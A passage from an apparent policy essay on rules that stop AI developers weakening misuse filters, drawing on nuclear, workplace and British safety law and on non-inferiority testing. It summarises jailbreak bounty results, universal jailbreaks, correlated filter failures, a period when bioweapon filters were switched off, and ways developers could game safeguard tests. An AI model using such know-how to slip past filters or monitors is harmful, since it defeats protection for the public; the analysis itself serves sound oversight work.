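The package would change 50.59 in two ways, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. Owners could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some calculation methods that the NRC now has to review, provided they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their methods and measuring the uncertainty.

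The first change has a clear advantage, since a number is easier to challenge than an engineer's opinion and easier to add up over several years. But together the two changes would let an owner both calculate the risk and revise the method of calculation, so the checking programme would have to catch a method that was wrong in the owner's favour. AI developers are already in this position when they measure a filter's performance with attack tools they built themselves.

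The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace many specific security requirements with general performance standards and let plants choose how to meet them. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers matters such as drug testing and fatigue, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. It says plants would remain adequately protected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the proposal would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defences against terrorists, and that its aim is simply to save them money.

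Such a reform could make 50.54(p) easier to satisfy even if its wording stayed the same. Suppose the NRC replaces a regulation requiring two alarm stations with a regulation requiring reliable alarms. Today, closing a station would violate the regulation, so an owner needs approval to do it. After the reform, the owner could decide for itself that one station was reliable enough. An equivalence test that refers to the regulations becomes easier to pass whenever the government relaxes them.

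### As safe as the standard

American workplace law has a purer equivalence test. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer that wants to depart from a safety standard can apply for a permanent variance. It must show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that its own method will keep workers as safe and healthy as the standard would. It must also tell its employees about the application, and they can ask for a hearing. If the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) grants the variance, its order sets out the conditions the employer must maintain. After six months, OSHA can change or revoke the order, either on its own initiative or when the employer or employees apply.

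Suppose a standard requires a metal guard over a blade, and an employer wants to use a light beam that stops the blade before a hand can reach it. To get a variance from the standard, the employer must show that the beam protects workers as well as the guard would. It doesn't have to prove that guards are useless or that its factory is unusual. But it can't get the variance by showing that the beam is cheaper and nearly as good.

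The baseline is the published standard, so this is a fixed floor. An employer that already has both a guard and a beam can remove the beam without a variance. The employer bears the burden of proof, but by a preponderance of the evidence, so it only has to show that its claim is more likely true than false. That could be too weak a test for a filter that might be very bad. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a candidate filter misses 2% of harmful requests and a 40% chance that it misses 8%. The candidate is probably better than an existing filter that misses 4%, so it would pass. But on average it would miss 4.4%, because the bad outcome is further from the baseline than the good one. A rule for AI filters could require stronger evidence when the possible loss is larger.

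The right to a hearing also has no obvious counterpart in AI. Workers know the machine, can see whether the beam works and have a strong reason to report it if it doesn't. The people protected by a biological weapons filter don't know how it works, and a public hearing on its weaknesses would help attackers. A regulator would have to find someone, such as an independent testing group with access to both filters, to argue in private for the people being protected.

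### When an old safeguard no longer seems worth its cost

British safety law takes costs into account but deliberately favours safety. Employers must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, relies on a 1949 court case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. On the HSE's reading, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the employer can afford the measure is irrelevant.

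What counts as gross disproportion depends on the danger. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, has no fixed figure, but *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (ONR, October 2025) repeats suggestions that a former head of the HSE made at a public inquiry. He suggested requiring safety spending of up to about twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and around ten times the benefit for higher ones. Suppose keeping an AI filter costs £8 million a year more than switching to a cheaper one, and prevents £4 million a year more in expected harm. A simple cost-benefit test would favour switching, but with a factor of ten, the developer would have to keep the better filter unless the extra cost exceeded £40 million a year. However, nobody can reliably estimate the harm a biological weapons filter prevents.

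The test becomes awkward when a safeguard is already in place. Suppose an oil platform needs a gas detection system that costs £3 million and prevents £100,000 of expected harm a year. With 20 years of production ahead, the benefit is £2 million. The cost is 1.5 times the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the operator installs the system. Eighteen years later it breaks down, and a replacement costs £3 million. Only two years of production remain, so the benefit is £200,000 and the cost is 15 times the benefit. The operator argues that it can leave the system broken.

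This is called "reverse ALARP", and Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) tells companies not to use it. The trade body reasons that if the operator installed the measure in the first place, repairing or reinstalling it must be good practice, and that companies have to follow good practice or provide something equivalent. The operator may leave the measure out only if the original reason for it has changed, for instance because there is no longer any gas to detect.

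The industry wrote that guidance to match the regulator's expectations. The HSE's own position is a little more flexible. It allows employers to relax controls when circumstances change if risks remain as low as reasonably practicable, but says the law rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE circular for inspectors that has since been withdrawn, said that relaxing controls "will be exceptional". Its two examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

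Both are facts about the danger, so they are good candidates for a list of exceptions written in advance, like the one in American water law. An AI developer might discover that a model can't help with a weapon after all, or might restrict the model to a few customers. Anthropic gave a reason of the first kind when it removed its commitment on distillation in 2024. Higher computing costs would not qualify, because they have no bearing on the danger.

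The ban on reverse ALARP can impose different costs on operators whose workers face the same danger. Imagine a second platform, identical to the first except that it never had a gas detection system. If it will close in two years, the ONR's approach to old nuclear sites suggests that its operator might not have to install one. The ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to make an improvement, if the closing date is irrevocable and usually no more than ten years away. So the first operator must spend £3 million, while the second might spend nothing. Someone judging on the merits would say that the first operator should be free to spend the £3 million on something that saves more lives.

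The best defence of the unequal treatment is that operators control much of the evidence. An operator that knows it can abandon a broken system has less reason to maintain it. The operator also estimates how long the platform will last, and can extend production later. AI developers could argue that a safeguard is not worth repairing far more often than oil companies can, because a model may be in service for only a year or two. Whenever a new jailbreak defeated a filter, the developer could say that the model would soon be retired and the filter was not worth repairing.

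The ONR allows other departures from good practice if companies show that the results are equivalent or better, and it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis instead. Its baseline is current good practice, so the standard rises as technology improves. Under such a rule, a developer could replace its filter with any method that worked as well as the good filters its competitors use, but could not justify a weaker method just by arguing that filters had become too expensive.

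### Who checks the comparison

The least burdensome control is to let the developer make the comparison and keep a record of it. This takes some staff time, and a better filter can go into service the same day. The weakness is that the developer also decides whether it needs anyone's approval. A plant owner that persuades itself a camera is as good as a guard never applies for an amendment, so the NRC has no chance to refuse one. A developer can persuade itself that a weaker filter is as good as the old one by choosing a measure on which the new filter looks good, dividing a large reduction into small ones, or offsetting a measurable loss with a vague gain such as better staff training.

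Someone therefore has to inspect the records. In 1995 the NRC's regional staff screened every change that owners reported and sent the doubtful ones to headquarters. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, the plan the agency approved in April 2026 uses about half the previous resources for security inspections and looks at a plant's overall security instead of checking a list of requirements. By 2028 owners will also lead the drills in which mock attackers test a plant's guards, now led by the NRC, and the agency will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC justifies the plan by its 25 years of experience. No AI regulator has comparable experience to justify starting with light inspection.

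Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. Suppose a weaker filter saves a developer $2 million and an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of discovering it. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the penalty is more than $20 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a single penalty would be less than the saving even if the inspector were certain to discover the weaker filter, though bad publicity might still deter the developer.

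A second control is to require the developer to give notice of a change and publish its reasons. Karnofsky saw this work inside Anthropic, where staff hesitated over changes they would have to explain. It is more burdensome than keeping records, because the developer has to persuade readers who may be hostile, and a waiting period delays the change. It can also help attackers, since an honest explanation of why a new filter is nearly as good as the old one may reveal where it is worse. Developers can avoid the pressure by writing in generalities, leaving out the test results or giving notice after the change, as California allows. A confidential notice to a regulator would protect the details, but the public couldn't object, and the notice would achieve little unless the regulator read it closely.

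Prior approval is the strictest control. American nuclear companies already need it for some ordinary changes. eCFR's *Changes to security practices and procedures* generally requires a site cleared to hold classified information to get approval before it changes its security procedures, floor plan or even name. The main drawback is that approval delays good replacements as well as bad ones. To evade it, a developer can describe a change as routine tuning, or retire the model and release a new one that has no previous filter to compare with. It can also stop updating the old filter until almost any replacement looks better. A rule would have to define a change broadly enough to include adjustments to settings, and carry the baseline over from one model to the next.

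Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many proposed replacements are bad and how quickly inspectors would find them. In the earlier example, a good replacement filter stops 200 more harmful requests a month than the current one, while a bad one lets through 400 more. If approval takes six months, 1,200 harmful requests get through that a good replacement would have stopped. If the developer decides for itself and inspectors take a year to discover a bad replacement, 4,800 extra harmful requests get through.

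On these figures, prior approval does less harm if more than one in five proposed replacements is bad, assuming the regulator always recognises the bad ones. That threshold would rise to one in two if inspectors found bad replacements within three months, and fall to one in nine if they took two years. A regulator that cuts inspections therefore has a stronger reason to require prior approval.

Each of the three controls could also cover a different kind of change. The developer could decide alone when the same tests show an improvement on every measure. It would give a month's notice when the results are mixed but within the margin, and would need approval for any replacement that is weaker than that or fails in a new way. The regulator would check a random sample of the changes the developer had put in the first group, because a developer would try to put the others there too.

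Under the middle view, outside approval would also address Karnofsky's worry about priorities. An equivalence test for each filter would stop a developer from weakening protection against biological threats to strengthen protection against cyberattacks, but an approver could allow the change after hearing the developer's case. The approver would find the two dangers just as hard to compare as the developer would, but would not benefit from the savings.

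### Pauses and other temporary safeguards

In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model after incidents, then restoring limited access with added monitoring. A pause is a very effective safeguard because it prevents anyone from using the model, so restoring any access is less safe. A ratchet rule that treated the pause as the new baseline would have barred OpenAI from restoring access, however good the monitoring was. Read literally, such a rule would bar developers from lifting any pause.

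If a ratchet rule kept developers from lifting a pause, they would respond by not pausing. Suppose staff receive a report of dangerous behaviour that has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, a pause would prevent harm worth 30 units, so the expected benefit of pausing is 6 units. If a pause costs the developer 1 unit a week and investigators need two weeks, pausing costs 2 units and is worthwhile. If the developer could not lift the pause for a year, it would cost 52 units, and the developer would have a strong reason to find the report unconvincing.

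One solution is to compare the restored service's safeguards with those in place before the incident. OpenAI's restored service would probably pass, because access was narrower and monitoring was stronger than before. But this standard is low. An incident is evidence that the earlier safeguards were not good enough, so matching them may not prevent another.

An exit condition deals with this by stating what has to be true before the pause ends. For example, a developer might restore access once it has found the cause and its monitoring catches the same behaviour in 95 of 100 staged attempts. The developer has to write the condition down before the investigation ends, or it may settle for whatever the repair achieves. Even then, the condition might be too easy to meet, or impossible to meet because the cause remains unknown.

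An expiry date prevents an endless pause, but it ends the pause regardless of the evidence. If a pause ends automatically after 30 days, the developer can wait out the month without repairing anything. The date would work better as a deadline for a decision. On that day the developer must show that it has met the exit condition, renew the pause, or ask an outsider to approve a different safeguard. If it does nothing, the pause continues. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the information and is losing money while it waits.

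Temporary reductions in protection need the opposite default. In an emergency, staff at an American nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions if they must act immediately to protect the public and see no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection. A licensed senior operator must approve the step first. An AI developer could have a similar exception for switching off a filter that had begun to block calls for medical help. The exception should expire automatically, so the filter comes back on unless someone makes a case for leaving it off.

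The ONR does not generally accept that a short duration alone justifies an increase in risk. It expects the operator to monitor conditions throughout and, if the risk becomes unacceptable, to reduce it as quickly as is reasonably practicable. Even a brief gap in an AI safeguard can let through many harmful requests. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, or about 333 a day, and misses 4% of them, which is about 13 a day. If the developer switches it off for one day, all 333 get through, about as many as in 25 ordinary days. Attackers who heard about the gap could send many more.

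The obvious objection is that if temporary safeguards don't count towards the baseline, a developer could launch every new filter as a six-month measure, renew it for as long as was convenient and then drop it. It could also describe a permanent reduction as a series of short ones. American workplace law limits this kind of abuse in its rules on temporary variances, which give employers more time to meet a new standard if they lack the necessary staff, equipment or finished building work. The employer must take all available steps to protect its workers and have a plan for complying. The variance lasts no longer than a year, and OSHA can renew it only twice.

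An AI rule could borrow these limits. A safeguard would count as temporary only if the developer, when introducing it, linked it to a particular incident or threat and set an exit condition and a deadline. After two renewals, an outsider would decide whether it should become part of the baseline. Ordinary improvements would count towards the baseline from the start, or after a trial period. Developers would still argue about what counts as an incident, and a company with several incidents a year could keep much of its protection temporary. An outsider would be more likely to notice this by reviewing all of the company's renewals together than by judging each separately.

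## How to tell whether a replacement is less effective

Most of the examples so far rank filters by the share of harmful requests they miss. A new filter can miss a smaller share and still protect people less, because it covers fewer topics, reacts later or fails completely once someone finds a single weakness. It can also protect people better but block more legitimate users. Anyone approving a replacement therefore needs to decide what to measure before looking at the numbers.

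### What the miss rate leaves out

Coverage is the range of topics, products and users that a safeguard applies to. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter. After the release, the researchers rewrote the filter's rules to let harmless uses through. The new filter covers less biology, but it is less effective only if some of the requests it now allows would help someone make a weapon. A ratchet rule that measured effectiveness by the number of blocked topics would have forbidden the change. A developer that expected this might have launched with a narrower filter.

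Wider coverage tends to bring more false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's original misuse filter, the version that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points was trained to block only information about chemical weapons. A version built the same way to also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%.

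Some safeguards act before the user sees a full answer and others afterwards. Anthropic's original filter scored each answer while the model was writing it and could stop it partway through. The slower monitoring in Anthropic's 2024 plan examines conversations later, which allows a more thorough analysis without keeping users waiting. Suppose a monitor recognises 99% of harmful conversations but takes a day, while a filter stops 96% immediately. The monitor may be better against a fraudster who needs weeks of help. It would be too late to stop someone who needs only one set of instructions, although it could still help investigators find that person.

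A filter that refused every request would miss no attacks. A ratchet rule that measures effectiveness as most people would, without counting false refusals, can therefore force a developer to keep a filter that is useless in practice. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. If a regulator had taken that prototype as the baseline, the developer would have had to match its robustness in a product that people could use.

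Two filters with the same 4% miss rate can also fail in different patterns. If the misses are scattered at random, someone who needs detailed answers to ten questions for a weapons project, and asks each question once, has practically no chance of getting all ten. Repeating the questions could eventually work, but it would give the developer many chances to notice. If the misses all come from a single weakness, someone who finds it gets all ten answers. That is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

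Finally, some misses help an attacker more than others. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice science exam, then repeated it under two attacks that could get past the original filter. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would have scored about 25%. Both attacks would count as misses, but the answers from the second would be much less reliable.

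### When someone has to choose the weights

Sometimes these differences don't matter, because one option is at least as good on every measure. Suppose the current filter misses 4% of harmful requests about biology and 10% of those about chemistry. A candidate that misses 3% and 8%, and is no worse in any other way, is better regardless of how important each subject is.

A second candidate misses 2% of the biology requests and 14% of the chemistry requests. For every hundred harmful requests on each subject, it stops two more about biology and lets through four more about chemistry. It is the better filter only if a missed biology request does more than twice as much harm as a missed chemistry request. Further testing of the filters won't settle that, because it depends on how bad the two kinds of weapon are.

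People may not need to agree on an exact weight, though. If one expert thinks a biology miss is five times as harmful and another thinks fifty, both should choose the second candidate. The choice is difficult only if some reasonable estimates are above two and others are below it.

A rule could avoid weighting the measures by requiring a replacement to be at least as good on every one. This becomes very strict as the number of measures grows. Suppose a candidate is slightly better than the old filter in all respects, but has a 10% chance of looking worse on any one test through bad luck. It would pass eight independent tests only 43% of the time. Using fewer measures helps, and so does setting a non-inferiority margin for each.

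Whoever writes the rule should also set the measures and any weights before the tests begin. Otherwise the developer can look at the results and then argue for weights that give its cheaper filter the higher score.

### How layers add up

Most of these comparisons involve several safeguards at once. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists seven kinds of safeguard for models under its ASL-3 protections, including real-time filters, later monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty.

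Suppose a developer has three layers that miss 10%, 20% and 30% of harmful requests. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%. The developer then replaces the first layer with a cheaper one that misses 20% and improves the third so that it misses only 10%. The share that gets past all three falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4%.

A ratchet rule that applies to each control separately forbids the change to the first layer, even though the changes together make people safer. A rule that applies to the whole set of controls allows that change.

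But the order of the two changes matters. If the developer weakens the first layer before improving the third, 1.2% gets through in the meantime, twice as much as before. Improving the third layer first is much safer, because only 0.2% gets through until the second change. Under a moving floor, however, that 0.2% becomes the new baseline for the whole set, so a developer that chooses the safer order can no longer weaken the first layer. To prevent this, the rule could let the developer register both changes in advance, require the improvement to come first, and compare the finished package with the original set.

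### When layers fail together

Multiplying the miss rates is only valid if the layers fail independently. Suppose the developer builds the new first layer and the improved third layer from the same AI model, and every request that gets past the third layer also gets past the first. Each layer still has the miss rate that the developer claimed for it, but the first and third together miss 10%, the same as the third alone. If the second layer still fails independently and misses 20% of those requests, 2% get through all three layers. That is 200 out of 10,000 instead of the 40 that the developer calculated, and more than three times as many as before the change.

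Sharma and colleagues compare their filters to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason. Every slice has holes, but a stack stops most things if the holes are in different places. It is less likely to stop attackers, because they keep searching until they find a place where the holes line up.

Developers can measure how much different safeguards' failures overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different filters scored the same attacks. Two filters built from language models tended to give similar scores. The scores from a probe, which checks the protected model's internal activity using very little compute, matched theirs less closely. Combining the probe with one filter stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, even though the two filters used more compute. Replacing one of those filters with the probe might therefore improve the whole set of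 safeguards, even if the probe were slightly weaker by itself.

The most direct test is to send the same attacks through the whole set of safeguards. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of attacks from their bounty programme. About 14% succeeded against a model that had only its own safety training. Adding a filter on incoming requests reduced this to 2%, and adding a second filter on the answers reduced it to 0.5%. The second filter let through about a quarter of the attacks that got past the first, a figure that accounts for any overlap between the filters, at least for these attacks.

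Even this test can miss a failure that lies outside the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, for example, that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. A single setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, two layers that looked separate, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer.

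An AI model that Anthropic later used to search the conversations flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but also believes it is now more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about.

### Anthropic's original filter and its successor

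Anthropic's replacement of its main misuse filter is the best-documented case of a developer swapping one AI safeguard for another. The new filter has better published figures, but the two filters' figures are harder to compare than they appear.

The 2025 results came from two versions of the original filter. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. The later version was practical enough to use, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. The well-known figures for the original filter, including the 4.4% success rate for jailbreaks, come from this later version.

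For the 2026 paper, Anthropic had people attack both its own implementation of the old design and the finished successor. It then counted the serious flaws they found in each, meaning those that attackers could exploit on most of the eight test questions.

| | Old design | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Serious flaws per thousand attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
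| Flaws that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (old design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

The new filter does better than the old design on every measure. If the old design added 23.7% to the computation required, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's claim that the new filter adds about 1%.

The size of the improvement in refusals depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third if measured from the 0.073% in the newer paper, and 97% if measured from the 1.74% that Sharma and colleagues reported for a filter covering all four kinds of weapon. The 0.38% figure is also uncertain, because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic said at the time that this increase was not statistically significant.

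The robustness tests also differed between the two systems. The old design protected one Claude model and the successor protected a newer one, which may have been better at refusing harmful requests on its own, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the filter matters far more than the model behind it. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the attackers practice questions with marking schemes. The higher reward and the practice questions should have made flaws easier to find, which makes the successor's result more impressive. However, one flaw is a very small count. If the successor had the same flaw rate as the old design, and each attempt were independent, testers would still have found no more than one flaw about 12% of the time.

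Anthropic designed these tests, and its AI-based marking system graded the answers. The paper later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, but peer reviewers don't normally repeat a paper's experiments. Most of the attackers were outsiders working for rewards. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but the paper gives no separate results from them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its protection instead of patching the one flaw.

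A ratchet rule would probably have allowed this replacement. Anthropic also has reasonable grounds to say that its filters are still at least as robust as the original, as it promised. But the result depends on the baseline. Between the old design and the successor, engineers tested a cheaper two-stage version, which refused only 0.036% of traffic. If that version had been the baseline and the rule had required a replacement to refuse no more traffic, the successor would have failed, even though it had a lower rate of serious flaws and cost about an eighth as much to run.

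### Protection that fades without a replacement

A comparison between two filters can also go out of date, because attackers learn. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by its original type of filter, and left the filter unchanged all week. Anthropic reported that nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a method the company judged universal. A test that ended on the fifth day would have missed all four successes. Real attackers might have needed longer, because an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an attempt had worked, and they could win prizes from the third day.

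Attackers also get better tools. In an update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) compared its automated attack system with the people in its bug bounties, using the same eight questions and three generations of filter. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. It took one to two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Outsiders don't have this system, but some may eventually build one like it. When a developer reports that skilled people failed to break its filter, that result depends partly on the people and tools available at the time.

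Developers therefore need to test the old and new filters against the same up-to-date attacks. Suppose that in December a developer is still using attacks it collected in January. The old filter still misses 4% of them, and a new filter misses 5%. On attacks collected in December, the old filter misses 12% and the new one misses 6%. A rule based on the January attacks would keep the worse filter in place.

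A new model can make each missed case more dangerous, and it can also weaken safeguards that depend directly on the model. A probe that reads one model's internal activity has to be retrained for the next. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, so they can catch less if a new model's reasoning reveals less. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

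Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring a developer to retest its safeguards at regular intervals and whenever it releases a new model. If the miss rate had risen above the permitted limit, the developer would have to repair the safeguard or restrict access by a deadline. This duty would be heavier than a ratchet rule because the developer would be accountable when attackers' progress weakened a safeguard, as well as when its own decisions did. Anthropic won't promise that much, saying it will maintain the "rigor" of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

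A promise to test rigorously is honest, since nobody knows what attackers will invent, but an outsider would struggle to check it. A developer can also test a filter as carefully as it did a year ago and end up with one that stops half as much. A deadline for repairs may be a fairer demand than a guaranteed miss rate, because a developer has more control over how quickly it responds to a new attack than over whether someone finds one.

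### What the ratchet should hold in place

A ratchet rule can apply to the safeguard itself, to its measured performance or to the risk that remains. The rule is easiest to enforce if it applies to the safeguard itself, because an inspector only has to check whether a filter, for example, is still there. But a developer can keep a filter and make it nearly useless. The developer can raise the score at which the filter blocks a request, exempt its largest customers or stop retraining the filter on new attacks.

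A control can also fail by accident while appearing to be in place. During the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues found that a software error outside the filter let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had recognised a harmful answer. In the contractor case, Anthropic had a good filter that wasn't running on one set of platforms. A rule about controls therefore has to specify where they must run and require logs to show that they did. But such a rule would also stop a developer from replacing a filter with a different kind of safeguard that worked better.

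Measured performance is closer to what matters and leaves the developer free to choose its methods, but it is easy to manipulate through the choice of test. In the bounty programme for the prototype, only four reports recorded a success on the most resistant of the ten questions, while more than 30 did on the easiest. A developer could make a weaker filter look stronger by replacing a few easy questions with resistant ones. It could also change the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers were long and technical but probably of little use to an attacker, so the scheme had exaggerated the damage. A developer that wanted a cheaper filter could switch filters and correct the scheme at the same time, then present the lower scores for attacks as an improvement in safety.

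An outsider can prevent much of this by choosing the questions, keeping some of them secret and running them on both filters. The test should cover the whole set of safeguards, since the layers may fail together. It should also assess each kind of threat separately. Otherwise the developer could offset a weaker biological filter with a better fraud filter, and people would again have to argue about how much weight each threat deserves.

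People ultimately care about the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A rule based on this risk would give the developer the most freedom, but it would also be the hardest to check. The remaining risk depends on how many people attempt an attack, how many get past the safeguards and how much harm each can do. Suppose the share of harmful requests that a developer's filters miss rises from 4% to 8%, and the developer says that better vetting has halved the number of attackers. If this is true, the risk is unchanged. But few attackers identify themselves, so the developer can choose an estimate that shows no increase in risk.

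Developers can get such estimates wrong even when they are trying to be accurate. In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the risk from its models as very low, while its filters were still off on the contractor platforms. The report did not cover those platforms. In August the company raised its rating for February from very low to low, The Next Web reports.

A ratchet on remaining risk could also require a developer to improve safeguards it had not changed. If a product became three times as popular and attracted three times as many harmful requests, the developer would have to cut the share its filters miss to a third of its previous level to keep the total missed from rising. A more capable model would raise the requirement again. Some people would welcome this because the danger to the public would have grown. But the rule would also limit how fast a company could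 grow and improve its models, and lawmakers who want such a limit should say so.

For most misuse filters, a ratchet rule should probably hold constant the measured performance of the whole set of filters against each kind of threat, because someone outside the company can repeat the test. Rules about particular controls are still useful for logging and for ensuring that filters run everywhere they should, since a test of the filters won't reveal that someone has switched them off. Estimates of remaining risk fit better in an application for an exception, where the developer has to defend its assumptions to someone who can refuse the request.

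## What the rule does with an untested alternative

A developer often has to decide whether to replace a safeguard before it has much data on the replacement. Under a rule based on measured performance, the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a new filter missed 8 of the 200 attacks it was tested on. That is 4%, the same as the current filter, but with so few attacks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Since 200 attacks are too few to establish whether the new filter is weaker, the old one stays if the developer has to show that the new one is at least as good, and the new one goes in if a regulator has to show that it is weaker.

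### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever rules on an untested replacement can reject a better safeguard or accept a worse one. Requiring the developer to prove that the replacement is at least as effective makes the first mistake more common, while requiring the regulator to prove that it is less effective makes the second more common.

The harm from a mistake depends partly on how long it lasts. If a bad replacement lets through 400 extra harmful requests a month and the developer notices after two months, 800 extra requests get through. If a good replacement would have stopped 200 more a month and the rule keeps it out for two years, 4,800 get through that it would have stopped. Wrong rejections tend to last longer because nothing draws attention to a good filter that was never used, whereas a bad filter in service leads to incidents and complaints.

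When a safeguard already works well, a bad replacement can do far more damage than a good one can prevent. If a filter misses 4% of harmful requests, a replacement can lower that rate by at most 4 percentage points but could raise it by as much as 96. Detecting a bad replacement quickly also helps less if the harm is irreversible, since a developer can't take back instructions for making a pathogen. So the better the old safeguard works, the stronger the case for requiring the developer to prove that the replacement is no worse. That case weakens once attackers have broken the old safeguard. If a published trick makes the current filter miss 30% of harmful requests, a replacement that would miss 8% on a pessimistic estimate is still a large improvement.

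The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If a replacement can go ahead until someone proves it weaker, the developer may do best by not testing it. Requiring the developer to show that the replacement is no weaker forces it to run the tests, and it is usually the only party able to run both filters. But a rule that demanded more testing than the replacement was worth would be a poor one, as in Huber's example of the pesticide that never reached the market.

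### Testing for "no worse"

Medical researchers have a standard method for this kind of decision, the non-inferiority trial. A new drug may be cheaper or easier to take than the old one, and doctors would accept it if it worked about as well. An ordinary trial that finds no difference doesn't show that it does, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the new drug by assuming at the start that it is worse by at least the non-inferiority margin. The drug passes only if the results make that assumption implausible.

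The same method works for two filters. A standard formula gives the number of attacks, n, that the tester needs to try on each:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (m + p_A − p_B)²

Here p_A and p_B are the true miss rates of the old and new filters, and m is the margin. The two z values depend on how much risk of error the tester accepts. z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of passing a filter that is worse by the full margin, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of passing a filter whose true miss rate is p_B. The term in square brackets measures random variation, and the denominator reflects how far the new filter's miss rate is from the rate at which it should fail.

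If both filters miss 4% of attacks and the margin is one percentage point, the test needs about 4,750 attacks on each filter. The z values add up to 2.487, and 2.487² × 0.0768 / 0.0001 is about 4,750. If the new filter misses only 2%, about 400 attacks on each are enough, because its miss rate is three points below the 5% limit instead of one.

| New filter's true miss rate | Attacks needed on each filter |
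|---|---|
| 2% | about 400 |
| 3% | about 1,040 |
| 4% | about 4,750 |
| 4.5% | about 20,100 |
| 5% | no number is enough |

The developer doesn't know which row it is in when it plans the test. If it hopes for 2% and uses 400 attacks, a filter exactly as good as the old one will pass only about 18% of the time. *Determining the sample size required*, a study of tests for medical devices, found a similar problem in simulations that compared a device with a fixed benchmark of 95%. With a margin of three points, a test on 200 cases had a 46% chance of showing that a device was non-inferior, and a test on 800 had a 94% chance. A strict burden of proof and a small testing budget therefore keep out many replacements that are as good as the existing safeguard.

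An AI developer can send the same attack to both filters, which is an advantage over doctors, who can usually give a patient only one of the two treatments. If each filter misses 4% of attacks, and half of the attacks that one misses also get past the other, about 2,470 attacks are enough, roughly half as many as before.

Choosing the margin is harder than doing the arithmetic. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, American and European drug regulators consider two limits on how much worse a new drug may be, and use the narrower. The first preserves part of the old drug's benefit, typically at least half. The second is the smallest loss that would matter to patients. The first limit would be too loose for a good misuse filter. Anthropic's original filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so a replacement that preserved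 half of that benefit could let through 45%. A regulator would have to rely on the second limit and decide how many more harmful requests the replacement may miss.

People accept a margin because the new option has some other advantage, and that advantage also needs evidence. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, describes stents designed to dissolve in the body. Their designers expected them to cause fewer rare late blood clots and require a shorter course of medication, but these advantages turned out to be absent or even reversed. A developer that asks for a margin because its new filter refuses fewer harmless requests should have to show that it does.

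### How a careless test passes a bad filter

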